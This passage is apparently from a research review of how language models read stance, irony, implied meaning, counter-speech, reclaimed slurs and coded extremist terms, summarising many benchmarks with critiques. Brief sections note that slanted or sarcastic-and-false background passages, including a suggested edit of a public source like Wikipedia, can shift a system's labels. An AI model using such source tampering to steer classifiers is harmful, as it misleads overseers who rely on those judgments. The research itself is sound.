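| Adding ordinary worked examples | 47.1 |
| Debate between several copies of a model | 47.1 |
| Debate between imagined cultural camps | 31.0 |

By the paper's counts, 87 of the 187 tweets were "against" and only 5 were "favor", so answering "none" every time would have scored about 51 percent. Half of the methods in the table scored no higher. In the debate between cultural camps, the model answered "favor" 105 times.

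Many of the remedies shifted the model toward a different label instead of improving its classification of individual texts. For example, an instruction to check whether the text is really about the target led the model to answer "none" in 142 of 154 cases, although "none" was correct in fewer than half of them. Such a shift can still raise the overall score if it offsets a model's bias. Niu and Zhang gained almost 4 points of macro-F1 on 2,899 texts of all difficulties by applying special instructions to the harder 27 percent.

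Some of these tweets may not contain enough information for any prompt to work. A person would want to see the conversation around the tweet or know something about its author, and an encyclopedia article can't supply either.

### Passages with a stance of their own

Background knowledge ought to help a model with texts like the tweets about Univision. Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, tested whether general information about a target helps. They gave eight language models tweets from three datasets, covering 12 targets, with and without a passage about the target. The passage came from Wikipedia or from web search results summarized by GPT-4o mini.

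They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite each Wikipedia passage to discreetly favor or oppose the target, with instructions not to change the facts. The table shows macro-F1 for three of the models on tweets about COVID-19 measures and the health official Anthony Fauci.

| Added passage | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| Wikipedia | 67.2 | 53.5 | 54.7 |
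| Web summary | 67.9 | 51.1 | 45.4 |
| Wikipedia, slanted against the target | 63.8 | 48.0 | 46.8 |
| Wikipedia, slanted in favor | 69.3 | 50.6 | 51.3 |

The ordinary Wikipedia passages lowered accuracy for all eight models on all three datasets, though sometimes by less than a point. The largest fall in macro-F1 was 15.7 points with the ordinary Wikipedia passages, 18.3 with web summaries and 27.9 with a slanted passage. On tweets about politicians, macro-F1 rose for some models even though their accuracy fell.

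To find out why, Nguyen and Kim asked each of four models what stance it saw in the passage, and then measured how far its answers about the tweets moved toward that stance:

net adoption rate = share of tweets given that label with the passage − share given it without the passage

For example, if a model considers a passage hostile to its target and labels 40 of 100 tweets "against" without the passage and 46 with it, the net adoption rate is 0.06. The average rate was positive in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The changes produced more wrong answers than right ones for every model and dataset, so the passages were not simply helping the models notice real opposition. The length of the passage had no clear relation to the drop in performance.

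These models confused the stance of a reference passage with the tweet writer's. Telling them to reason step by step and not to adopt the passage's stance did not reliably prevent this. Even with those instructions, Claude 3 Haiku lost an average of 16.7 points of macro-F1 on the COVID-19 tweets. Training on examples that included the passages removed most of the loss, but about half of the trained versions still did slightly worse than versions without any passage.

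If an overseer reads a conversation together with a news report or a file on one of the participants, the tone of that material may therefore influence its judgment of what somebody meant. Nguyen and Kim also point out that someone could edit a public source such as Wikipedia to change a system's labels.

### Guesses about the writer

A model may also judge a text by the kind of person who seems to have written it. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, looked for this in GPT-3.5 and four small open models. They sorted existing posts by two features, African American versus standard American English, and how difficult the text is to read. An automatic classifier identified the dialect. For difficulty they used the Flesch formula, in which a higher score means an easier text:

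score = 206.835 − 1.015 · (words / sentences) − 84.6 · (syllables / words)

A post averaging 10 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word scores about 87 (easy), while one averaging 25 words and 1.7 syllables scores about 38 (difficult).

The researchers then compared recall, which is how often a model recognizes a stance in posts that express it, across different groups of posts. Their measure, equal opportunity, is the recall in one group minus the recall in the others. If a model recognizes opposition to legal marijuana in 50 percent of the simple posts that express it and 90 percent of the more complex ones, the measure for simple posts is −0.4.

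The gap for the model Mistral reached −0.4 on marijuana. Most models were less likely to recognize opposition to the drug in simply written posts and more likely to label complex posts as opposed, as if educated people disapproved of it. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 also tended to label complex posts as opposed to gay rights. The models showed little bias of this kind on abortion. The average size of the gap across all targets ranged from 0.07 for Llama 3 to 0.20 for Falcon.

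Dialect made less difference, with average gaps of 0.04 to 0.09. The paper's abstract presents an association between African American English and opposition to Trump as a significant finding, but the detailed results describe very little bias, with one model, Flan, showing a slight tendency to make this association. Only 339 of the tweets were in African American English. The averages are also based on absolute gaps, so random variation alone would put them above zero.

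The results for complexity are stronger, but they don't prove that the models' labels reflect a stereotype about the writers. Dubreuil and colleagues used posts by different people making different arguments, so their measure can't separate style from content. People who write long sentences may also make more concessions or argue less directly, which could make their stance harder to recognize. A better test would be to write the same argument in simple and in complex language and check whether the label changes. The marijuana collection is also small, with only about 180 posts against legalization.

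### Could tone alone produce these scores?

Tone alone is unlikely to explain GPT-5.6's results on conversations. A system that labeled positive tone "favor" and negative tone "against" would reverse the stance of every text in which tone and stance conflict. They conflict in 27 percent of the tweets in SemEval-2016, but GPT-5.6 reversed only 1.4 percent of the conversations in ZS-CSD. Even if conflicts were only a quarter as common in ZS-CSD, a system that followed tone would have made about 175 reversals instead of GPT-5.6's 35. Jev reversed 14 percent, so tone could have decided many more of its answers.

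This estimate is rough because ZS-CSD lacks the sentiment labels needed to count the real conflicts. It also doesn't account for other shortcuts. For example, a model may know which camp usually makes a certain argument, and get the label right without working out what this speaker meant. The dataset has been public since 2025, so a recent model may also have seen some of the answers during training.

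*Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to holding the wording fixed, because 62 percent of its 70,931 Weibo posts have at least two targets, each with its own stance label. GPT-4o had to find the targets itself and scored 74.5 on stance for those it identified well enough. That score pools all the targets, so it doesn't show how often the model got both stances right when a post supported one target and opposed another. The dataset is also skewed toward easy cases, because the researchers started the labeling with answers from three language models and discarded posts on which no two of them agreed.

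Nguyen and Kim tested the opposite requirement. They changed the accompanying passage but kept the speaker's words and the target the same, so the right answer did not change. The models often changed their answers anyway. These models were from 2024 or earlier, and the October comparison did not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Sonnet 5 with such passages.

ZS-CSD would allow a stricter test of current models with little extra work. A researcher could take conversations with a clear stance and test models on each claim and its negation, for example "Parents should not check their children's homework". Negating the claim would swap "favor" and "against". Repeating the test with only the last message would show whether a model had needed the rest of the conversation.

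## How current models do on irony and implied meaning

Researchers test models on irony with three tasks. Some ask the model whether a text is sarcastic. Others ask it what the speaker meant, usually as a multiple-choice question. A few ask it for the speaker's attitude toward a particular target, which is stance detection on ironic texts.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Drivel-ology*, give an example that shows the difference between detecting irony, interpreting it and identifying stance: "I deeply admire Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit, so I bought all his merchandise." A model may correctly label the sentence ironic without recognizing that it mocks people who turn politics into shopping. A model that interprets the joke correctly still has to assign a stance. The writer is against that kind of activism, but readers can't tell from the sentence what the writer thinks of Guevara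 himself.

Wang and colleagues collected over 1,200 texts that look absurd but make a hidden point, and tested separately whether models could recognize them and interpret them. DeepSeek-V3 distinguished them from proverbs, quotations and plain nonsense with 82 percent accuracy. When models had to choose the hidden point from five options or "none of the above", none scored above 27 percent. Guessing would get half of the labels right but only a sixth of the interpretations, so the gap between the scores exaggerates how much better the models are at recognizing the texts than at interpreting them. The models are also old now.

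Language models are the best at labeling sarcasm, according to *RAM-SD* (2026), although their answers vary with the wording of the prompt and they miss cultural nuances. The correct label also depends on who is asked, as the tweets labeled by their own writers showed. The label alone doesn't give the speaker's stance. For example, "You are so slow!" is ironic praise when said to a friend who has won a race.

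### People and models on the same questions

Most of the detailed evidence comes from tests in which a model chooses the speaker's meaning. In an early and influential one, *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) gave seven models nearly the same multiple-choice questions that 374 people had answered. The questions covered white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, humor, whether two sentences form a coherent story, and replies that openly break one of Grice's maxims.

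In one irony question, a father is driving with two children who fight all the time, and says "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The correct answer is that he doesn't want to listen to their arguments. The literal answer is that he enjoys their fighting. The other two options mention the air conditioning and his wife's birthday.

Labeled options like these show what kinds of mistakes a model makes and how often. People usually chose the correct answer, sometimes the literal one and rarely anything else. The best models made similar mistakes, though OpenAI's text-davinci-002 chose the literal answer more often than people did. The larger models did worst on humor, irony and broken conversational maxims, while the smallest scored no better than chance. All seven models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the questions.

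When Hu and colleagues also removed the stories and kept only the remarks, accuracy fell most on irony, for both people and models. This makes sense, because nothing in the father's words suggests that he is being ironic.

In another experiment, they shuffled the stories' sentences or words. The best models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. A shuffled story about the car still contains the word "fighting", so a model could take a pleasant remark that follows unpleasant words to mean its opposite. This shortcut depends on word polarity, but it would give the correct answer for many textbook examples of irony.

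### From written examples to television dialogue

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, reused most of these questions in November 2026 and added others based on dialogue. Their benchmark has 943 questions in English and 943 in Mandarin Chinese, in three parts:

- **Constructed items:** 165 questions per language from the set that Hu and colleagues used. The Chinese versions replace names, idioms and cultural references where necessary.
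- **Brief dialogue:** 718 indirect replies per language that mean yes or no, such as "I'm more of a night owl" in answer to "Are you a morning person?"
- **Extended dialogue:** 60 questions per language about scenes from *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese comedy *My Own Swordsman*, divided equally between humor, irony and broken maxims. Cao and colleagues shortened the scenes and changed the characters' names.

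The study tested eight models with three wordings of each instruction, and with the models' built-in reasoning turned off or minimized. For comparison, ten native speakers of each language answered the extended dialogue questions. The table shows the percentage of irony questions answered correctly; guessing among the four options would score 25.

| | English, constructed | English, dialogue | Chinese, constructed | Chinese, dialogue |
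|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 97 | 95 | 96 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80 | 85 | 81 | 78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77 | 50 | 76 | 85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65 | 48 | 63 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53 | 35 | 53 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 47 | 53 | 33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51 | 35 | 43 | 42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Native speakers | not tested | 85 | not tested | 90 |

Most of the weaker models did much worse on dialogue than on the constructed stories. One likely reason is that the stories include the fact that exposes the irony. In one story, John finishes "way ahead of the other competitors", and in the next sentence his friend calls him slow. In one of the television scenes, Alex asks Ben, who has a stiff neck, whether he has considered a massage. Ben answers, "I relish the thought of a stranger covering my body with oil". Nothing in the scene contradicts him, and plenty of people enjoy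 massages. To catch the irony, a reader has to notice that someone who wanted a massage would hardly describe it that way.

Gemini-3.5-Flash gave 73 correct answers out of 75 on the constructed English irony and 57 out of 60 on the dialogue, so its accuracy hardly changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better on the English dialogue. These models have probably learned enough about how people talk to infer the missing premise. Irony questions may also be easier to answer once a model has detected the insincerity, because the correct answer is often the opposite of the literal one. Humor and broken maxims require a more specific inference, and Gemini's accuracy fell from 100 to 78 percent on English humor and from 98 to 87 percent on maxims.

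Gemini may also have seen the television scripts in training. But memory should help most with the humor questions, where the correct answer is the original punch line, and Gemini did worst on those. With only 20 irony dialogues per language, small differences between models mean little. The native speakers were told to go with their first interpretation, so Gemini's lead over them is less impressive than it looks.

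### Which wrong answers models choose

On the constructed irony questions, more than 84 percent of the models' errors were literal readings. On the English dialogue, the figure was 54 percent for models and 45 percent for native speakers. On the Chinese dialogue, it was 76 percent for models and 15 percent for native speakers, who made only about 20 errors in total.

The models did worse on English dialogue than on the constructed questions, and the increase in errors was in answers based on some detail of the scene rather than on what the speaker meant. By the paper's figures, these rose from less than 6 percent of all answers to about 19 percent. Part of this increase may come from the wrong options, which Cao and colleagues wrote specially for the dialogue. Literal readings were common in both sets but don't explain the difference, since they made up at least 28 percent of all answers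 on the constructed questions and about 25 percent on the dialogue.

A wrong interpretation can still imply the right stance. These are the options for Ben's remark:

| Option | Type of answer | Implied stance toward getting a massage |
|---|---|---|
| He finds the idea very unappealing | correct | against |
| He is enthusiastic about it | literal | favor |
| He thinks massage therapy is an underrated profession | based on a detail | probably favor |
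| He prefers to use a heating pad | unrelated to his intent | probably against |

A researcher could reuse these questions as a stance test by naming a target and asking whether Ben is for or against it. For a system that judges people's attitudes, choosing the heating pad answer would be a much smaller mistake than choosing the enthusiasm answer.

Cao and colleagues also asked models to write down what the speaker really thought or wanted before answering. This raised average accuracy on all the extended dialogue by 3 points in English and 6 in Chinese, and literal readings made up a smaller share of the errors. A general instruction to think step by step slightly increased that share. Gemini, which had little room to improve, did slightly worse overall with either instruction.

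### Missing hostility and imagining it

The same models can miss an insult in one remark and wrongly detect one in another. In *VakyArth*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested five models on questions that native speakers wrote in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one Punjabi example, someone arrives late and their aunt says that the VIP has come, so the program can begin. The remark is sarcastic, but all five models interpreted it as a warm welcome. In another, an older relative tells a younger one that they look thin. Punjabi speakers recognize this as a conventional expression of concern, but all five models interpreted it as mockery.

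Models do much better when they have answer options to choose from. Gemma-4-31B, the best model overall, averaged 86 percent when choosing among four interpretations. In a second format, models had to say whether a single statement followed from a text, contradicted it or did neither. Gemma averaged 43 percent, less than the 57 percent or so it would have scored by always answering "contradiction". When a statement contradicted what the speaker meant, models said that it followed 54 percent of the time, which Singh and colleagues attribute to literal reading. The two formats used different questions, so the options may not account for the whole gap. As in the second format, someone reading a real conversation has no list of possible meanings to choose from.

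In *DRInQ* (May 2026), Arai and Ren kept a question's wording fixed and changed the situation. When a stern father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a video game, he is telling her to stop playing. When a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, she is implying that she hasn't finished her own. The model reads the question and its situation, then chooses what the speaker is implying from five options. The wrong options would make sense in other situations, so the model can't identify the answer from the question alone.

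GPT-4o wrote most of the situations and interpretations. Human annotators then chose the best interpretation of each situation, and Arai and Ren kept the 819 cases on which at least four of five annotators agreed. On a harder subset of 400, people averaged 88 percent, while OpenAI's o3 scored 67, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65 and GPT-5 scored 62.

This gap exaggerates how far models are from people. Arai and Ren chose the harder cases partly because models had disagreed with the annotators on them. On all 819 cases, GPT-4o scored 82 percent. The human score is also inflated if it comes from the annotators who set the correct answers, since they would match those answers at least 80 percent of the time. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier.

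Arai and Ren found that models repeatedly attributed hostility to speakers when people didn't. In one case, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, whether they need help carrying them. People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Models also gave too much weight to incidental details, such as a parent's sheepish expression.

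These mistakes come from inferring too much, unlike literal reading, which infers too little. In stance detection, they lead the model to read support as opposition when there is no irony. Arai and Ren tried telling models to interpret speakers charitably, or to ignore details with no clear bearing on the question. Such instructions helped the smaller models but made little difference to the larger ones. The most effective instruction told the model to consider the question by itself first, and then consider how the situation changed its meaning. With the best instructions, GPT-5 nano improved from 41 to 73 percent on the full set.

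### Asking what else the speaker could have said

Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, trained models to compare a remark with what the speaker could have said instead. If Ben had wanted a massage, he would probably have said something like "Yes, I've booked one for Friday." He dwelt on the stranger and the oil instead, which makes enthusiasm less likely and distaste more likely.

The Rational Speech Acts model uses the same kind of reasoning. Ben's wording can itself be evidence of irony, whereas only the storm showed that Nora was being ironic about the weather. If reluctant people are four times as likely as eager ones to describe a massage as Ben did, a listener who started with even odds should be 80 percent sure that he doesn't want one.

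Park and colleagues used no human-labeled examples and no stronger model as a teacher. For Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, the training worked as follows:

1. **Writing the problems.** The model wrote 1,000 short topics, such as meal preparation, and combined them with types of implied meaning. From these it produced 6,000 usable problems, each with a situation, a question and a reference answer.
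2. **Filtering them.** The same model judged whether each problem was clear and really required an inference. Park and colleagues subtracted its probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes", and discarded the lower-scoring half.
3. **Demonstrating the comparison.** The model solved the remaining 3,000 problems with special instructions to consider what else the speaker could have said and what that would have meant. It then judged its own answers against the reference answers, which left 2,816 solutions.
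4. **Removing the instructions.** Park and colleagues trained the model to produce these solutions from the problems alone, so that it would learn to make the comparison without a reminder.
5. **Practicing.** The model then tried several answers to each problem. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that were in the right format and that the original model judged correct. Park and colleagues left out problems that were already too easy to teach it anything.

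A control model went through the same steps, except that its instructions in step 3 told it only to reason about the meaning in context. The table shows percent accuracy on three existing tests. Hu and colleagues took their questions from PragMega. Ludwig has indirect replies that mean yes or no, and MetoQA has expressions that stand for something associated with them, such as "the White House" for the US government.

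| Qwen3-14B | PragMega | Ludwig | MetoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.7 | 82.7 | 71.8 |
| Control, without the comparison | 84.6 | 84.3 | 76.2 |
| With the comparison | 85.8 | 86.5 | 80.3 |
| People | 86.4 | 86.2 | 80.0 |

The full method raised the average by 5.5 points for the larger model and 5.4 for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The control raised the larger model's average by 3.0 points, so more than half of that model's improvement came from general practice on problems about implied meaning, and the other 2.5 points came from the comparison with alternatives. On PragMega, the only one of the three tests with a separate set of irony questions, the comparison added 1.2 points, which could be chance. The largest gain was on MetoQA, which has little to do with speakers' attitudes.

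GPT-4.1 mini sorted the errors on PragMega by type, with moderate agreement with human reviewers. Errors in which the model missed the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, and literal readings fell from 30 to 15, but inferences that the text didn't support did not decrease. Thinking of alternative remarks evidently helps a model move beyond the literal meaning, but doesn't keep it from reading too much into a remark. The training may therefore do little to prevent mistakes like the one about the groceries.

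The quality of the training also depends on a model's judgment of its own answers. When Park and colleagues checked 100 of these judgments, 80 matched the human consensus.

### Sarcasm in retrieved passages

Models often encounter sarcasm in tasks that aren't about sarcasm. Many systems give a model passages retrieved from the web as background for answering a question. In 2024, Google's search summaries presented a joke about eating one rock a day as real advice.

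*Reading with Intent* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) measured whether sarcastic passages make a model's answers worse. The models answered factual questions, so the task did not directly test whether they understood the speaker's meaning or stance. Each question came with ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia. In one version, language models had rewritten every passage sarcastically while keeping the facts. In another, some passages were sarcastic, and half of those also contained false information, including wrong answers to the questions.

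The researchers then used another model to rewrite the sarcastic passages in a neutral tone. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original passages | Sarcastic, facts kept | Same, made neutral | Some sarcastic and false | Same, made neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 49.0 | 46.9 | 50.7 | 48.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama2-70B | 47.6 | 46.4 | 52.3 | 42.7 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 44.1 | 42.3 | 43.5 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
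| Qwen2-72B | 49.2 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 44.6 | 44.3 |

Sarcasm alone lowered scores by 0.5 to 2.1 points, while passages that were both sarcastic and false lowered them by up to 6.5. Making the tone of the false passages neutral changed the average by less than half a point, so most of the drop probably came from the false information rather than the tone.

A careful reader might treat sarcasm as a warning not to take a passage at face value. Llama2-7B may have done so to some extent, since it did worse once the false passages sounded neutral. The other models showed little sign of doing so. However, people would not necessarily have recognized the false passages as jokes. In a related study, *Emotional RAG LLMs* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2024), people rated passages that models had rewritten in 11 tones, including sarcasm. The passages averaged only 3.2 out of 5 for conveying the intended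 tone.

The benefit of neutral rewriting is also hard to interpret, because both Llama models did better with the neutral rewrites than with the original Wikipedia passages. The rewriting must therefore have helped them in some way besides removing sarcasm. All four models are several generations old. The system had also warned them about emotional language and labeled the tone of each passage, and a model without that help might lose more accuracy.

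Slanted background passages hurt performance more in Nguyen and Kim's stance tests, perhaps because sarcasm can leave the answer to a factual question unchanged.

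## The same words with opposite attitudes: quotation, reclaimed slurs and coded language

Someone who writes "Feminism is a divisive force in society" opposes feminism. Someone defending feminism may repeat the phrase word for word while replying that people come to believe this when they have only read feminism's critics. Conversely, a speaker can use coded language to express contempt in words that look harmless to outsiders. In both cases, the wording matches the speaker's stance much less closely than it does in ordinary texts.

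A model can get these cases wrong because it lacks a fact, such as who is speaking or what a term means within a community, or because it misreads the speaker despite having the facts it needs. A tester can distinguish the two causes by supplying the relevant fact. If the error disappears, the model probably lacked it.

### Quoting a claim to reject it

People who answer hateful or false posts, a practice called counter-speech, often have to repeat what they oppose. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can tell such replies from the original posts. They used pairs of a hateful or false statement and a reply to it. In 1,826 pairs, the reply and the statement shared a run of 3.4 words on average. The rest of the reply usually contains the clue that distinguishes it from the statement, such as "The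 claim that…" or "is inaccurate".

Three OpenAI models judged whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it, and whether the text was itself hate speech or misinformation. The table shows GPT-4's errors, in percent.

| GPT-4's error | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Took a reply's mention for use | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Took a harmful post's use for mention | 4.4 | 3.9 |
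| Flagged a reply as harmful | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| Failed to flag a harmful post | 20.0 | 8.0 |

GPT-4 leaned toward "use", while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned toward "mention". GPT-3.5 Turbo misclassified only 8 percent of the replies to misinformation as use, but half of the misinformation itself as mention.

When GPT-4 mistook mention for use in a reply, it flagged the reply as harmful 15.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent when it recognized the mention. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that mistaking mention for use leads to wrongly flagging replies as harmful. The figures fit that explanation, but some replies may be confusing enough to cause both errors. GPT-4 did not flag most of the replies it misread, so its judgment of harm did not depend on the distinction between use and mention alone.

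Errors varied with the subject of the reply. GPT-4 flagged 12 percent of the replies to hatred of Jews, but only about 1 percent of those to hatred of women or migrants. It also made more errors on replies with quotation marks, which ought to make a mention obvious. Among replies to misinformation, it flagged 25 percent of those with quotation marks and 10 percent of those without, although few replies contained any.

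The paper also compares the vocabulary of flagged and cleared replies to misinformation. According to its text, models more often flagged replies with words such as "vaccine" and "gene", and more often cleared those that called a claim "fake" or "lying". Its formula defines the two groups the other way round. The formula is probably a mistake, but if it is right, the models were flagging replies for condemning misinformation in strong terms.

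Gligorić and colleagues then taught GPT-4 the distinction in the prompt. They defined use and mention, stated that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave worked examples, and told the model to reason step by step. The share of replies that GPT-4 wrongly flagged fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent for hate speech and from 10.2 to 4.2 percent for misinformation. It still caught 78 percent of the hate speech, down from 80. Either the instruction or the examples alone produced roughly half of the improvement for hate speech.

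GPT-4 could evidently make the distinction but often failed to apply it unprompted. But the test contained no hateful posts disguised as quotation, and a model that has learned not to flag mentions might fail to flag those too.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the closest recent test uses different material and much smaller models. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text. They used HateCheck, a public set of short invented texts that each test a specific ability of hate speech detectors. The smallest guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, flagged between 64 and 66 percent of the counter-speech as unsafe. That model is designed to check requests to chatbots, so the result is weak evidence of how a model like GPT-5.6 would read the same replies.

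### Keeping the text and changing the author

With reclaimed slurs, a tester can keep the whole text the same and change only the author, whereas a reply to a hateful post always differs from the post in some words. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) did this in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, using 109 templates based on tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They replaced the slur in each tweet with a blank and filled it with each of eight slurs for LGBTQ people.

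Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether the resulting posts were harmful. They considered 15.5 percent harmful when they assumed the writer belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4 percent when they assumed the writer was an outsider. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, since most of the listed kinds of harm, such as using a slur pejoratively, counted only if an outsider committed them. But the language models received the same definition, so they could have applied the same rule.

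The published precision and recall allow a rough estimate of how often each model flagged harmless posts by in-group authors. When given only the text, GPT-3.5 flagged about 80 percent of them and Llama 2 about 70 percent. Telling Llama 2 that the author belonged to the group did not lower its rate. Four worked examples with explanations lowered it to about 20 percent, and lowered GPT-3.5's to just under 40 percent. Llama 2 therefore needed both the fact about the author and examples of how that fact should affect the answer.

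Some posts show that their author belongs to the group, for example by saying "us". Dorn and colleagues report that models did worst on these, with F1 scores of 0.24 or less. The low scores are misleading, because the recall figures imply that only about 15 of these 464 posts were harmful. With so few harmful posts, even moderate over-flagging makes precision very low. The same rough method suggests that GPT-3.5 flagged about 60 percent of the harmless posts of this kind, a smaller share than it did overall, so the clue apparently affected its output, but not enough.

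Dorn and colleagues also measured how much the annotators' judgments and the language models' scores depended on which slur filled the blank. The choice of slur explained at most 5 percent of the variation in the annotators' judgments, but at least 19 percent of the variation in the models' scores when the models were given only the text. The models' share fell as the prompt supplied more context. Since nothing else in the text had changed, this is direct evidence that word polarity affected the models' scores.

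### The November 2026 audit of reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested more systems on the 300 posts that Chance and colleagues had gathered, which contain the f-word, the b-word or the n-word. Four are general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildChat), and four are moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). The baseline was Perspective API, which its owner is retiring.

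The models had to classify each slur as reclaimed or derogatory. The gold label was the majority vote of the community annotators, who had barely agreed with one another. Under these labels, 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would be 59 percent accurate. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that figure, and only when their prompts included definitions of the two labels. WildGuard had the lowest accuracy, at 37 percent, because it flagged every reclaimed use and nearly all the derogatory ones.

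When Chance and Chang pooled the three slurs, the systems' agreement with the community labels (kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system had a negative kappa, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04. Perspective API is an extreme case of reliance on a word, because it gave every post containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40 for attacking an identity group. Neither moderation systems nor general models did consistently better.

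Some of these apparent errors may not be misreadings, because the annotators had answered on the assumption that the author belonged to the group. The basic prompt did not mention that assumption, and the moderation systems that only return a safety flag could not be given it. In the original study, when annotators were told to assume nothing about the author, they called the use derogatory in 58.5 percent of their answers. A system that labelled most of the posts derogatory would have agreed with most of those answers.

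The gold label "derogatory" is also doubtful. The annotators chose between two kinds of reclaimed use and "neither", and Chance and Chang converted "neither" to "derogatory". But a post can quote or discuss a slur without reclaiming it or insulting anyone. Nearly half of the posts come from DynaHate, a collection of texts that people wrote to fool hate speech detectors, so those posts don't express a real speaker's stance.

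To compare the systems, Chance and Chang also had to count a flag from Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard as the answer "derogatory", because these systems only report whether a text is unsafe or a request is harmful. This is fairly reasonable for Llama Guard 3, since the reason listed with its flags was nearly always hate. But WildGuard lists no reason, and it processed the posts as if they were requests to a chatbot. ShieldGemma's written policy prohibits racial slurs, and a system with such a policy might detect that a slur is used affectionately and still flag it.

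Chance and Chang also tested whether definitions help. In a longer prompt, they defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community. F1 for "reclaimed" rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Omni-Moderation and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Because the prompt added the definitions and the assumption together, the study can't show which helped.

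ShieldGemma's policy instead gained a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the probability it gave for a violation fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal. Most of the gain therefore came from flagging fewer posts, which raises the score on a test where most posts are reclaimed uses but would also let more real abuse through.

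The paper concludes that definitions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. With the longer prompt, explanations for all three slurs often repeated the prompt's words, including "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride", and lost details specific to each slur. "Reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of the label "derogatory".

That last result may arise because a model can use the same terms to explain that a use is *not* reclamatory, and a method that counts words can't detect the difference. The decisions also changed substantially, with gains of up to 0.27 in F1. But the explanations are a poor guide to how a model decided, because the same terms appeared whichever label it chose.

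The general models in the audit date from 2024 or earlier, and three of the four are small. The audit did not test recent models such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Sonnet 5, which made far fewer stance reversals than weaker systems on Chinese conversations.

### Dialect mistaken for hostility

A whole dialect can cause the same error as a single word. Sabadin and colleagues recount that Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that hate speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American. The classifiers had learned this partly from their training labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in.

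That experiment is especially informative because the tweets stayed the same and only the reader's knowledge changed. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, instead compared the scores that toxic-bert, an older and widely used classifier, gave to different posts, which may also differ in content. On average, posts in African American English scored 1.8 times as high for toxicity as posts in standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for hatred of identity groups. Ghimire emphasizes that such scores lead to removals only once a platform sets a threshold, so a rule that looks neutral can silence one group more than another.

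Friendly insults cause similar trouble. In a 2021 study that Sabadin and colleagues cite, an automated tool rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults, partly to practice coping with real hostility. White nationalists can express contempt in polite words, which such a tool is likely to score as harmless.

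These findings are about toxicity and hate speech classifiers, most of which are older than today's language models. Dubreuil and colleagues found much smaller dialect effects when they asked language models to identify a speaker's stance toward a named target.

### Hostility in innocent words

Extremist groups develop vocabularies that outsiders can't follow. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from two forums, one misogynist and one white supremacist, and tested what language models understood of them. For each forum, an expert sorted 3,050 words into those that would suggest the user belonged to the group and those that would not. Seven models then did the same.

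The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an F1 of 80.0 out of 100 on the misogynist forum's words and 64.4 on the white supremacist forum's. Spelling partly explains the first score, because users of the misogynist forum build many of their terms from a few recurring parts. Without those terms, the score fell to 71.0.

Understanding the terms is a separate task. Llama 3.3 defined 300 words from each forum, and experts checked the definitions. Without any context, it defined 44.7 percent of the words from the misogynist forum correctly. With ten posts that contained the word, it defined 90.3 percent correctly. On the white supremacist forum, it defined only 73.5 percent correctly with ten posts, probably because many of the forum's terms are abbreviations or symbols that the surrounding text doesn't explain.

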